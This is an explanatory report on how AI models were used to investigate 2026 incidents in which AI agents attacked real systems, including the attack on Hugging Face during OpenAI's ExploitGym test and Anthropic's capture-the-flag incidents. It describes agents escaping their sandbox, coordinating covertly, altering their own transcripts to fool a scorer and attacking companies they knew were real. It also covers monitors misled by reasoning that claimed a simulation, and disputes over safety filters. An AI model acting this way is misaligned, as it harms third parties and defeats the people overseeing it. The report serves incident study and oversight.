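# Which AI Should Investigate an Incident Caused by AI

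## Why investigators use AI, and three investigations from 2026

An AI-caused incident is an event in which an AI system's own actions did harm or broke limits that people had set for it, even if a person wrote the task or a company misconfigured the machine. Investigators then have to work out what the system did, in what order and, if possible, why. The evidence is mostly text. It includes logs from the computers the system touched and, where the company that trained the model (its developer) kept them, transcripts. A transcript records the actions a model took in one run, the results that came back and often its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. These records can hold more text than any team could read, so investigators hand much of the reading to another AI, the investigating model. The system being investigated is the examined model.

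Researchers defined AI forensics as a field before investigators practised it. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, offered a first working definition and placed the field within AI safety, modelling it on the computer forensics that police and companies already use. A few months later Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, asked how anyone could establish that an AI system had caused a particular event, and why, but they had to invent a case to work on. "AI forensics" can also mean using AI to speed up ordinary digital investigations, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, warn readers not to confuse the two meanings. In the summer of 2026, three sets of investigators combined them by using AI to investigate AI.

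### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using software tools. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards in its released products, inside a sandbox that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. Each agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves a successful break-in, by exploiting one specified flaw. ExploitGym's makers estimate that about 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

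On July 8 some of the agents discovered that a shared internal store of software packages let them leave notes for one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board that resulted, and more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. Within hours the agents had a way to generate flags without solving the task. They did not simply submit these flags, because they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI had set up no such check, but the board's largest projects were attempts to fool it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for clues to how the supposed scorer worked.

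About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to between July 11 and July 13, and lists production credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories among the losses. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, when it still did not know which model had attacked it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on July 21.

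Agents had already been leaving each other notes in the same package store since May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI's responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic described three cases on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

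Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target in four separate runs. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In each run, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The model used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model that could not reach its assigned target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one firm's application. It stopped when it concluded that the firm was real. In the fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after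 trying and failing to abort its task.

Each run involved a single copy of Claude working for between 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic found no coordination between agents. One transcript records each whole run, so the hard part was finding seven such transcripts among millions. In the OpenAI case, anyone reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face has to trace the interconnected actions of hundreds of agents.

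### The three investigations

Hugging Face investigated an attack on its own systems. Its monitoring, which already used a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion, and the company then used AI agents to analyze the attacker's action log. It first tried hosted models, which run on their provider's computers, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone with the hardware can download the trained parameters and run them. Hugging Face self-hosted the model, running it on its own machines. A later Hugging Face timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives a fuller count of about 17,600 recovered actions, in about 6,280 clusters, over a little more than four days.

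Wijk and Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the same attack from inside OpenAI. They spent six days there over three visits, working on questions they had agreed with the company in advance. On the first visit they started with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more. They suspected that this set missed most of what had happened, and OpenAI later found that it covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant agent activity. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple text search for every agent that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. To test whether that was enough, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had AI agents search for the action that had written each one. The agents found it for 93. From this and some partial matches, Wijk and colleagues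 concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity in the period, though the transcripts had gaps and covered only a bit over 90 percent of that activity.

Anthropic began its investigation on July 23 and by the next day had found its first three incidents in a scan of 141,006 runs. The scan relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a group of transcripts with internet access. Staff came across those transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, which was to conduct an independent investigation, and found the fourth incident in them. Anthropic then expanded its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe.

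| Investigators | Dates in 2026 | Records | Investigating model | Relation to the examined models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July; first findings on July 16 | More than 17,000 logged events | GLM-5.2, self-hosted | From another developer |
| METR and Redwood Research (Wijk and colleagues) | Six days between July 29 and August 16; published August 26 | About 1,300 transcripts; more than 70,000 messages and files | GPT-5.6 Sol, supplied by OpenAI | One of the two models in the attack, and a sibling of the other |
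| Anthropic | From July 23; published July 30 and September 9 | 141,006 runs; then 481 million transcripts, filtered to 9.2 million | AI agents for the first scan; Claude, version not named, for the second | Same family |

In the table's last column, a sibling model is another model from the same developer, usually trained with much of the same data and methods.

The three investigations did not need AI equally. A few analysts could have read Hugging Face's 17,000 log entries, but Hugging Face said AI did in hours what would usually take days, which matters a great deal during a live intrusion. People could not have done the job at OpenAI, where many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. A transcript of three million tokens takes about 150 hours to read at an ordinary pace, so 1,300 of that length would take one person about a century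 of full-time work. The investigators spent roughly $400,000 worth of free credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts. In Anthropic's second scan, a person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would need more than 75 working years.

### The work an investigating model does

Investigators first have to find the relevant records. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve sweeps over their full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behavior, such as attacking Hugging Face, tampering with transcripts or trying to alert a human. For each stretch of text, GPT-5.6 Sol listed the matching entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. The figure of 700 attacking agents is a model's count from one of these sweeps, which people then spot-checked.

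Building a timeline can be difficult. OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators had their agents look for points where an examined agent had learned the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested this method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for them. At Hugging Face, building the timeline was one of four jobs. The others were extracting traces that defenders can use to recognise the intruder, listing the credentials it had touched, and separating real damage from decoy activity.

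Classifying messages helps investigators reconstruct what happened over time. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the message board by project. This let the investigators see agents drop other work for the attack on July 11, until the attack accounted for roughly 60 percent of the board's messages and files.

The model's judgment matters most in the next stage, when it reads the agent's chain of thought, proposes why the agent acted as it did, and drafts findings. The agents working for Wijk and colleagues produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The three humans found that these agents were often unreliable, but could check only part of the analysis against the transcripts. Much of what they knew about particular episodes came from a model's summary.

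### What an investigator can reach

Even a very good investigating model is limited to the evidence it is given. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that what an investigation can establish depends more on access than on the type of AI system involved, and they sort access into three levels. With white-box access, the investigator has the model's weights (its trained parameters), its training data and the records of how it was made. With grey-box access, the investigator has material from around the deployed model, such as logs, prompts and traces of its actions, but not the weights. With black-box access, the investigator sees only inputs and outputs, and needs the developer's cooperation for anything more.

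In their invented example, a financial firm uses another company's AI assistant, which starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The developer, with white-box access, links the behavior to corrupted examples in the model's later training and reports this with high confidence. The firm, which has logs and prompts, can show that a suspicious document in the assistant's reference store does not reproduce the behavior by itself, which supports a finding of medium confidence. An outside regulator can demonstrate that the assistant behaves badly but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in what people fed it. By the time the regulator looks, the developer has also updated the model. To help outsiders avoid studying the wrong model, Dehghantanha and Homayoun want developers to supply "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behavior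 and the exact model and settings that produced it.

They also point out that the contents of a chip's memory, or the exact text in front of the model at a given moment, vanish almost at once unless someone had arranged to record them. Weights and training data last, and often explain the most, but they usually stay with the developer, so the party that suffers the harm is badly placed to explain it. Law can help with evidence between these extremes. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, which raises the minimum that a grey-box investigator can expect to find. The scheme is a proposal that its makers have not yet tried on a body of real investigations, and they say that even white-box methods indicate a cause without automatically proving it.

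The 2026 cases support the main idea, though none fits a level exactly. Hugging Face had detailed records of the agents' actions but no access to the model behind them, and it inferred that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues corrected this after reading the agents' chains of thought. They concluded that learning how the scorer worked had been the stronger motive, since many agents were already sure that their tasks had no solution. But they could not question the research model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could report what the agents had written, but could not test whether the agents would have acted differently if they had faced different facts.

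Anthropic could run that test, and it changed its account as a result. In July, relying largely on what Claude had written about being in a simulation, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". For the September assessment, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior; the model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness, and concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. No investigating model could have got that result by reading alone. Even with full access, Anthropic did not find a single root cause in the model's training.

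### Five things to weigh

Five considerations affect which of the available models an investigator chooses. Capability is whether the model can follow records of this length and difficulty and report them correctly. Refusals occur when the model, or a filter around it, declines the request, which is a constant risk when the evidence consists of attack commands. Confidentiality is about who else can see the evidence once the model has it, including stolen credentials and other people's data. Independence means that no one with a stake in the result controls the investigation. A conflict of interest exists when someone who can influence the finding has a stake in it, as is likely when a developer's model reads the evidence about that developer's own products.

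These conflict with each other. Hugging Face kept its evidence in house and used a model from a developer with no part in the attack, but that model, GLM-5.2, was its second choice, made during an emergency. METR and Redwood had GPT-5.6 Sol with its security filters switched off, but they depended on the company they were investigating for that access, and copies of the same model had joined the attack. Anthropic had the deepest access of the three, but it was judging its own product.

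## How well a model can reconstruct an incident

An investigating model has to find the relevant records, put the events in order and judge what they mean. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. In the investigations of 2026, AI was most accurate at ordering events. Its searches found a lot of evidence but missed some that was important. People had trouble checking its judgments about what the agents were doing and why.

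### How METR and Redwood delegated the reading

Wijk and colleagues ran twelve sweeps with GPT-5.6 Sol. In each sweep, the model read every transcript in pieces small enough to process at once. For each entry it listed, the model gave an explanation, a rating from 1 to 5, a reason for the rating and, where one applied, a subcategory. The investigators had developed the rating scale with help from AI.

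A second layer of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which the investigators call analysis agents, then read the highest-rated entries in the lists and random samples that included some from each subcategory. They went back to the transcripts for context, and sometimes had another agent read a whole transcript and answer questions about it. Then they reported how common and how serious the behavior was and described the most noteworthy episodes.

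In the last step, the three human investigators read the agents' write-ups, many entries from the message board and selected passages of the transcripts. Analysis agents had picked most of those passages, but the investigators also read some chosen at random and some that OpenAI's researchers pointed out.

The random samples in the second step may help the analysis agents notice entries that the first pass rated wrongly, but not entries that it never listed. Spot checks have the same limit. A person who checks listed entries can catch false alarms, but has to read the passages that the model skipped to find what it missed.

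Processing speed limited how many questions the investigators could ask. OpenAI first let them process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and later to 400 million. If the average transcript were three million tokens long, one pass over all 1,300 would take more than an hour and a half at the first rate and about ten minutes at the last. Twelve passes would take most of a day at the first rate and about two hours at the last.

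After that, the bottleneck was human attention. The investigators had little time to read the results of the sweeps on large joint projects and on team structures, or the final version of the sweep on evading security checks. They quickly read a fourth set of results, about other organizations the agents had hacked on the way to Hugging Face.

### What the analysis agents got wrong

One analysis agent left out a large amount of data while preparing an early figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, allowed to look for anything interesting, made many claims that did not hold up when checked, though it also found some real conflicts between agents.

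False alarms do little harm when the list is short. The sweep for agents that thought about alerting a human produced ten hits, of which three to six were real. A person can check ten passages, but nobody could read the records of 700 agents during a six-day visit.

Some counts also depended heavily on the wording of the criteria. One sweep found that at least 20 percent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50 percent. Anthropic, which also used models to classify much of its evidence, is most confident in results that compare two conditions, because a classifier that is too strict or too lenient will usually be so in both. It advises more caution about an absolute rate from a single classifier. By that standard, the count of 700 attackers should have a wider margin of error than an hourly trend measured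 by one classifier.

The most serious miss was that a sweep for deception failed to detect agents altering their own transcripts, which were the investigation's evidence. Wijk and colleagues found examples only in follow-up work. They added a dedicated sweep on their third visit and eventually found altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, more than 7 percent of the set. Even the dedicated sweep missed cases they knew about, including alterations by the agent that had founded the message board. The wording may have contributed to the original miss, because the sweep on the second visit covered attempts to deceive humans, and the agents were altering records to fool an automated scorer.

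The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher, with similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written more useful reports. But they also write that a similar investigation in the time they had would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. Without it, they would have had to leave nearly all the transcripts unread. Changing their prompts improved the results somewhat, so some of the errors came from the instructions, not only the model.

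That defense is much weaker for a small incident. When a few analysts could read the whole log, as with Hugging Face's 17,000 entries, they can check each important claim against it, so an investigator has less reason to accept such errors.

### How much of the evidence they had

A model can find only what is in the files it has. On the first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had gathered by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an analysis agent look for the transcript each came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found the transcripts for three of those.

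OpenAI later searched more carefully and found six of the same fifteen messages, so the analysis agent had missed half of what could be found. Fifteen messages are also too few for a firm estimate, since three out of fifteen is compatible with a true share anywhere from 4 to 48 percent. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25 percent of them, which narrows the range to roughly 20 to 30 percent. Allowing for some misses, OpenAI put the true share near 30 percent.

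The missing records affected the investigators' account of what happened as well as their totals. On the first two visits, they thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a phase of some joint project. From the fuller set of records, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. They also learned only then that agents had succeeded in altering transcripts.

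OpenAI's text search for the board's address, made for the third visit, produced 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. When the investigators repeated their test on the fuller set, the agent found the exact action behind 93 of 100 fresh messages. For six more it found an agent in the set that had written the message, or had written a script that posted it, but not the action itself. It could not place the last one. (The published breakdown of the six adds up to seven, perhaps because one message fits two of its rows.)

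How good this result is depends on what counts as success. The table gives exact 95 percent confidence intervals, each showing the range of true shares for which the observed sample would be unsurprising.

| What counts as covered | Messages out of 100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action is in the transcripts | 93 | 86% to 97% |
| The above, plus two messages that clearly came from an agent in the set | 95 | 89% to 98% |
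| The above, plus four that probably did | 99 | 94.6% to just under 100% |

The investigators say they could read a bit over 90 percent of the activity, which is consistent with the first row. Much of the rest was lost to resets, which returned an agent's machine to an earlier state and erased the recent part of the record. A separate estimate put the loss from resets at 3 to 4 percent.

The last row is relevant to whether the set included the right agents. Wijk and colleagues conclude that their agents accounted for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is the most likely reading, but it relies on the four probable matches, and the interval extends slightly below 95 percent.

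Even with a perfect score, a few agents that posted little but did something important could be missing, because the test measures messages rather than agents. The board held about 63,000 messages from the period, not counting shared files, so an agent that posted only once had about a 1 in 630 chance of appearing in the sample. At the lower end of the interval, about 3,400 messages would come from agents outside the set.

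The sample also came only from the main board. Agents exchanged files through outside services and Hugging Face itself too, and an earlier board had been active elsewhere in the package store for five hours before the main one began. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned communication within the store, and the investigators' scans suggest that little took place outside it. But an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the main board would have been missing from the sample, and probably from the text search too.

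A sample of surviving messages cannot reveal deleted ones. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but saw no attempt succeed, and they think deletions probably did not change the record much. They could not check this because they did not have the transcripts from the last days before the copy.

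### The incident that Anthropic's first search missed

Anthropic reported three incidents on July 30, the earliest from April, but missed one from January. People, rather than a model, noticed the gap. In September, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an agentic search, in which AI agents choose where to look, because of the volume of transcripts and because it wanted to disclose quickly.

An agentic search can follow a lead that no one thought of in advance, but it can be hard to say afterwards exactly what it covered. The company's second scan instead applied one filter, for signs of internet access, to all 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from many tests unrelated to security. Claude then read the transcripts that the filter kept, which were just under 2 percent of the total.

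This can also fail if a transcript contains none of the signs or if Claude misreads one that does. But an investigator can describe the filter, test it separately and say what it excludes. OpenAI's search for the board's address had the same advantage. In both cases the investigators got closer to a complete set by selecting records with a simple rule and having a model read them.

The second scan found all four known incidents, but this is weak evidence that it would have found a fifth. Its true detection rate could still be as low as 40 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. This estimate also assumes that unknown incidents resemble the known ones, and they may well be harder to spot.

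### Putting events in order

An analysis agent wrote a program to fill in the times missing from OpenAI's transcripts. The program found the moments when an examined agent had learned the real time, checked that each time came from a real response by the computer, threw out any that contradicted the order of the transcript, and spread the remaining actions evenly between the known times.

Wijk and colleagues tested the program by hiding one known time and having the program predict it from its neighbors. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 90 percent of errors were under about a minute, 99.8 percent were within five minutes, and the largest was about nine hours.

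As the investigators point out, this test overstates the method's accuracy. Known times tend to come in clusters, so most of the hidden ones were close to other known times. Estimates for long stretches with no known time, or near the beginning and end of a transcript, may be off by hours. The 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved gave a fairer check, since ten of them were for actions between known times. The estimates for those ten actions were within a few minutes of the exact times.

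Timing errors of a few minutes hardly affect an account of how hundreds of agents joined the attack over a morning. They matter more for establishing which agent did something first. One altered transcript entry seemed to date from before the message board existed, but the investigators now believe that date is a mistake in the reconstruction. They are also unsure whether three agents altered their records before the agent whose method later spread.

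The AI did well here partly because the investigators could check its work. It produced a program that they could run against times they already knew.

### Judging what the records mean

No such answer key exists for motives. To learn why agents joined the attack, the investigators had analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason those agents expressed. For 97 of the 100, the tags included learning about the scorer or gaining access to it. For 89, they included finding a solution or other agents' transcripts, so at least 86 were tagged with both kinds of reason.

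An analysis agent then labeled each agent's main motive, choosing the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. These labels are part of the evidence for the conclusion that Hugging Face had misread the purpose of the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they had no time to inspect the labels in detail and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The finding that nearly all the agents were interested in the scorer is much more reliable than the 60 percent figure, because it does not require a model to rank two motives that most of the agents shared.

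The same difficulty came up when the investigators sorted the message board by project. An analysis agent defined 56 kinds of work, and GPT-5.6 Terra assigned each message to one. Terra could not reliably separate messages about tampering with transcripts from those about tricking the scorer directly, so the investigators sensibly merged the two groups and published the coarser result.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which matters because several of the published episodes are based on its summaries.

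### Altered and misleading evidence

In an AI-caused incident, the system under investigation may have written much of the log and may have had reasons to change it, so the log may not be the neutral record investigators usually take it to be. All the altered entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests. They looked for subtler alterations and found none, but good forgeries are hard to find, and GPT-5.6 Sol had trouble following the background activity involved. Their main reassurance is indirect. The gap between crude tests and an alteration that leaves no trace is large, so they would have expected to see attempts in between.

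A second record that the agents could not reach offers better protection. Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the attackers' access on July 13, and OpenAI's transcripts also show agents losing access that day. To mislead an investigator about the date, an agent would have had to alter both records to match.

Evidence can mislead a language model even when nobody has altered it. The model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, through the same channel. An investigator can tell it to treat the evidence as material to analyze, but nothing guarantees that it will. It may accept a claim in the evidence as fact, or respond to a request in the evidence as if the investigator had made it. The message board was full of such requests. In tens of thousands of messages, AI agents asked other agents for help, assigned them work and urged them to take part. Some agents also gave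 malicious changes harmless-sounding descriptions.

Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, in which Claude Opus 4.8 does the first reading, on the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

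Hiding the chain of thought from the investigating model could also cause it to miss harm. In the third incident, an internal research model broke into a company's application and then stopped. The monitor raised the alarm only because the research model had recognized the harm in its reasoning. When the monitor saw only the actions and results, it flagged nothing. An investigator would do better to run the same model over the records twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and have a person examine where the two analyses differ.

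Surrounding context can mislead in the same way. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognized a result as coming from a real system in only three cases, about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic then showed each result separately to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79 percent of them to be from real systems. The original copy was in the middle of a task and the fresh ones were not, so the experiment does not directly test an investigating model, but it shows that the same model can reach opposite conclusions about the same evidence depending on the context. An investigating model also takes in that context when it reads a transcript from start to finish.

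### What benchmarks add

Benchmark makers know the answers, so they can see what a model missed, which is rarely possible in a real investigation. Several benchmarks published in 2025 and 2026 test models on security logs and incident response, though few of their results apply directly to the models used in the summer of 2026.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) comes closest to the work of tracing an intrusion. It uses 57 tables of logs from a controlled Microsoft cloud environment, with related pieces of evidence linked in a graph. A language model turned pairs of points in the graph into 7,542 questions. In each question, the starting point gives the background and the end point is the answer, so a model has to query the tables and follow the links between the two. The best model scored 0.606 out of 1. The benchmark first appeared a year before the attack on Hugging Face and predates GPT-5.6 Sol,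 GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos 5, so that score is a poor guide to what those models can do.

*IRCopilot* (May 2025) covers the wider job of responding to an incident. Its benchmark divides 12 objectives into 130 smaller tasks. Three security experts helped with the division and worked through the tasks themselves to confirm that the benchmark was sound. Dividing the work helps show where in a long investigation a model fails, but it also makes the job easier than a real one, in which nobody supplies the list of steps.

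Two more evaluations date from the first half of 2026. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), published in March, tests how well language models analyze security incidents. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, 2026) uses logs from Windows and Linux machines in more than 50 scenarios. Its four tasks range from sorting alerts, as Hugging Face's language model was doing before the attack, to finding how an intruder keeps access to a machine. Some scenarios contain only harmless activity. Without these, a model that reported an attack every time would score well.

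Anand tested five leading models and found that their performance and typical errors varied with model size, log format, prompt wording and task. Because a different log format or prompt may change the result, a trial on a sample of the actual records, checked against answers a person has worked out beforehand, is a better guide for an investigator than a ranking. Anand ran the tests before publishing the paper in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

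*SecLog-Bench* (October 2026), the newest of the group, also concerns reasoning over security logs. It cites related work on digital forensics, malware analysis and the order of steps in an attack, so researchers are now testing several parts of an investigation separately.

These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can find and connect evidence in logs. The hardest questions at OpenAI and Anthropic were instead about interpreting an agent's behavior, such as whether it had understood that its target was real or which of two reasons had led it to join an attack. A benchmark for such questions would need transcripts whose correct interpretation is already settled, but Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

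## Refusals and verified access

A model can analyze an incident's logs only if neither the model nor any filter around it refuses them. Intrusion logs contain many working attack commands, and the companies that host the strongest models block much of that material to keep attackers from misusing the models. Hugging Face and the investigators at OpenAI both ran into such blocks. Providers now offer verified access, which relaxes some safeguards for users whose identity and purpose they have checked, but an investigator who first applies after an incident may get an answer too late.

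### Where refusals come from

Some refusals come from the model itself. Developers train it to decline certain requests, and that training is stored in its parameters, so a provider that wants a model that refuses less generally has to train another version. Other refusals come from a safety classifier, a separate filter that checks requests or answers and blocks the ones it classifies as dangerous. A provider can turn a classifier off for one customer without changing the model. OpenAI described both layers in February 2026. It trained its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and ran automated monitors to detect suspicious activity. It warned that both could affect security professionals while it was still adjusting them.

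In May, OpenAI illustrated the difference with a request for code to exploit a known software flaw. The filter might stop the request and send the user to a verification page. If the request got past the filter, the model might still decline to write the exploit and offer something safer, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions or rules for searching logs. For a user with trusted access, the model wrote a vulnerable server, a working exploit and notes on how to fix the flaw.

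A model that answers a safer, easier question than the one asked can cause an investigator more trouble than an outright block, because a block is obvious and the substitute answer still looks like analysis. Rerouting carries a similar risk. Soni and Singh report in *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes cybersecurity queries to an older model. An investigator who overlooks the switch could mistake the weaker model's reading for the stronger one's.

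OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with its filters on and 2.0 percent with them off. The filters made almost no difference on this test because the model itself refused nearly everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0 percent, compared with 57.3 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

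The scenarios OpenAI lists are about carrying out attacks, while an investigator mostly asks what an attack did, so these figures do not mean that Sol would refuse 98 percent of an investigator's requests. When OpenAI's own investigators wanted Sol to read transcripts, the classifiers interfered, and turning them off solved most of the problem. Trained refusals probably matter most when an investigator asks a model to produce something dangerous, such as a working copy of an exploit to confirm how a break-in happened. Classifiers can also react to the material an investigator gives the model to read.

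### Why evidence looks like an attack

A command that copies a file of passwords looks the same in an attacker's terminal as in the victim's log. The main sign of a harmless purpose is what the user writes around the command, and anyone can claim to be investigating a breach. A classifier that allowed every request with such a claim would be easy to bypass. According to Soni and Singh, attackers in recent breaches tricked models into treating their work as legitimate defense.

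The work of investigators and attackers also overlaps. To find out what an intruder took, an investigator may need the model to decode a hidden program, explain the flaw it used and list the passwords it could reach. An attacker could use the same explanation to repeat the break-in. Anne Neuberger, a cybersecurity expert quoted by the think tank CEPA, observes that exploiting a network and defending it begin with the same steps. The two differ mostly in what people do with the model's answer, which the provider does not see.

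Refusals are probably a bigger problem when an AI caused the incident, because the agent's chain of thought may compare several ways into a system and explain why one failed. A filter can misclassify this as a person planning an attack with the model's help.

### The blocked requests at Hugging Face

When Hugging Face started its analysis, it sent hosted models large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channels the intruder had used to control compromised machines. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

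The disclosure does not name the models. In a technical timeline on July 27, Hugging Face identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The models evidently did some of the work, but not enough for the company to rely on them. It is unclear how much of the blocking came from classifiers and how much from the models' own training. The difference would have mattered if Hugging Face had sought verified access, because turning off a classifier does not remove refusals that come from training.

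After switching to GLM-5.2, the company advised other defenders to have a model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. It also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the providers.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that defenders in the middle of an incident cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get their accounts flagged. Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, wrote that guardrails had kept closed models from helping, and that he would rather see more emphasis on responsible use than on making the models themselves safe. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble.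 The analyst Shrenik Kothari, whom Soni and Singh interviewed, disagreed and wanted providers to keep their safeguards but give different users different levels of capability.

Delangue's business depends on open models, so he has a stake in the argument, but that is no reason to doubt that the blocks happened. The incident shows that a filter with no reliable information about the user can block a defender who urgently needs help. It is much weaker evidence that providers should remove their filters, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without them, and Wijk and colleagues think OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

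### Classifiers at OpenAI and Anthropic

Wijk and colleagues also ran into OpenAI's cyber classifiers when they began to analyze the transcripts, so for a time they worked under restrictions that the agents they were investigating had not faced. OpenAI then let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers, and they call this access "crucial for our work". For some of the analysis, OpenAI also gave them what they call a "rail-free" version of Sol, which presumably had less trained reluctance too.

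Both developers later checked what their classifiers would have done during the incidents. OpenAI found that its production safeguards would have flagged the models' high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents, and that they flagged over 40 percent of the turns in each incident transcript it tested.

These tests of the acting model show whether a filter would have interrupted it during an attack. They do not measure how often the same filter would block an investigator who later asks another model to explain the transcript. The investigator could be blocked less often, because the request is for a summary and the answer need not contain attack code, or more often, because an investigator sends many turns at once and any of them might set off the filter. A rate per turn is therefore a poor guide to the rate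 per request. If a filter flagged 40 percent of turns at random, a ten-turn passage would have a 99 percent chance of containing at least one flagged turn. Real flags probably come in clusters, which would leave more passages with no flagged turns.

An investigator can measure the second rate by sending the model a sample of similar records, perhaps from an old incident, and counting the blocks. The sample should include the most dangerous-looking material, since ordinary log entries may not trigger any blocks.

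### How blocks add up

Even a low block rate can leave a large job incomplete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator splits a log into 100 chunks and a filter has a 5 percent chance of blocking each one, independently. The filter would block five chunks on average, and the chance that all 100 pass would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. The block rate would have to be about 0.7 percent for the whole log to have an even chance of getting through.

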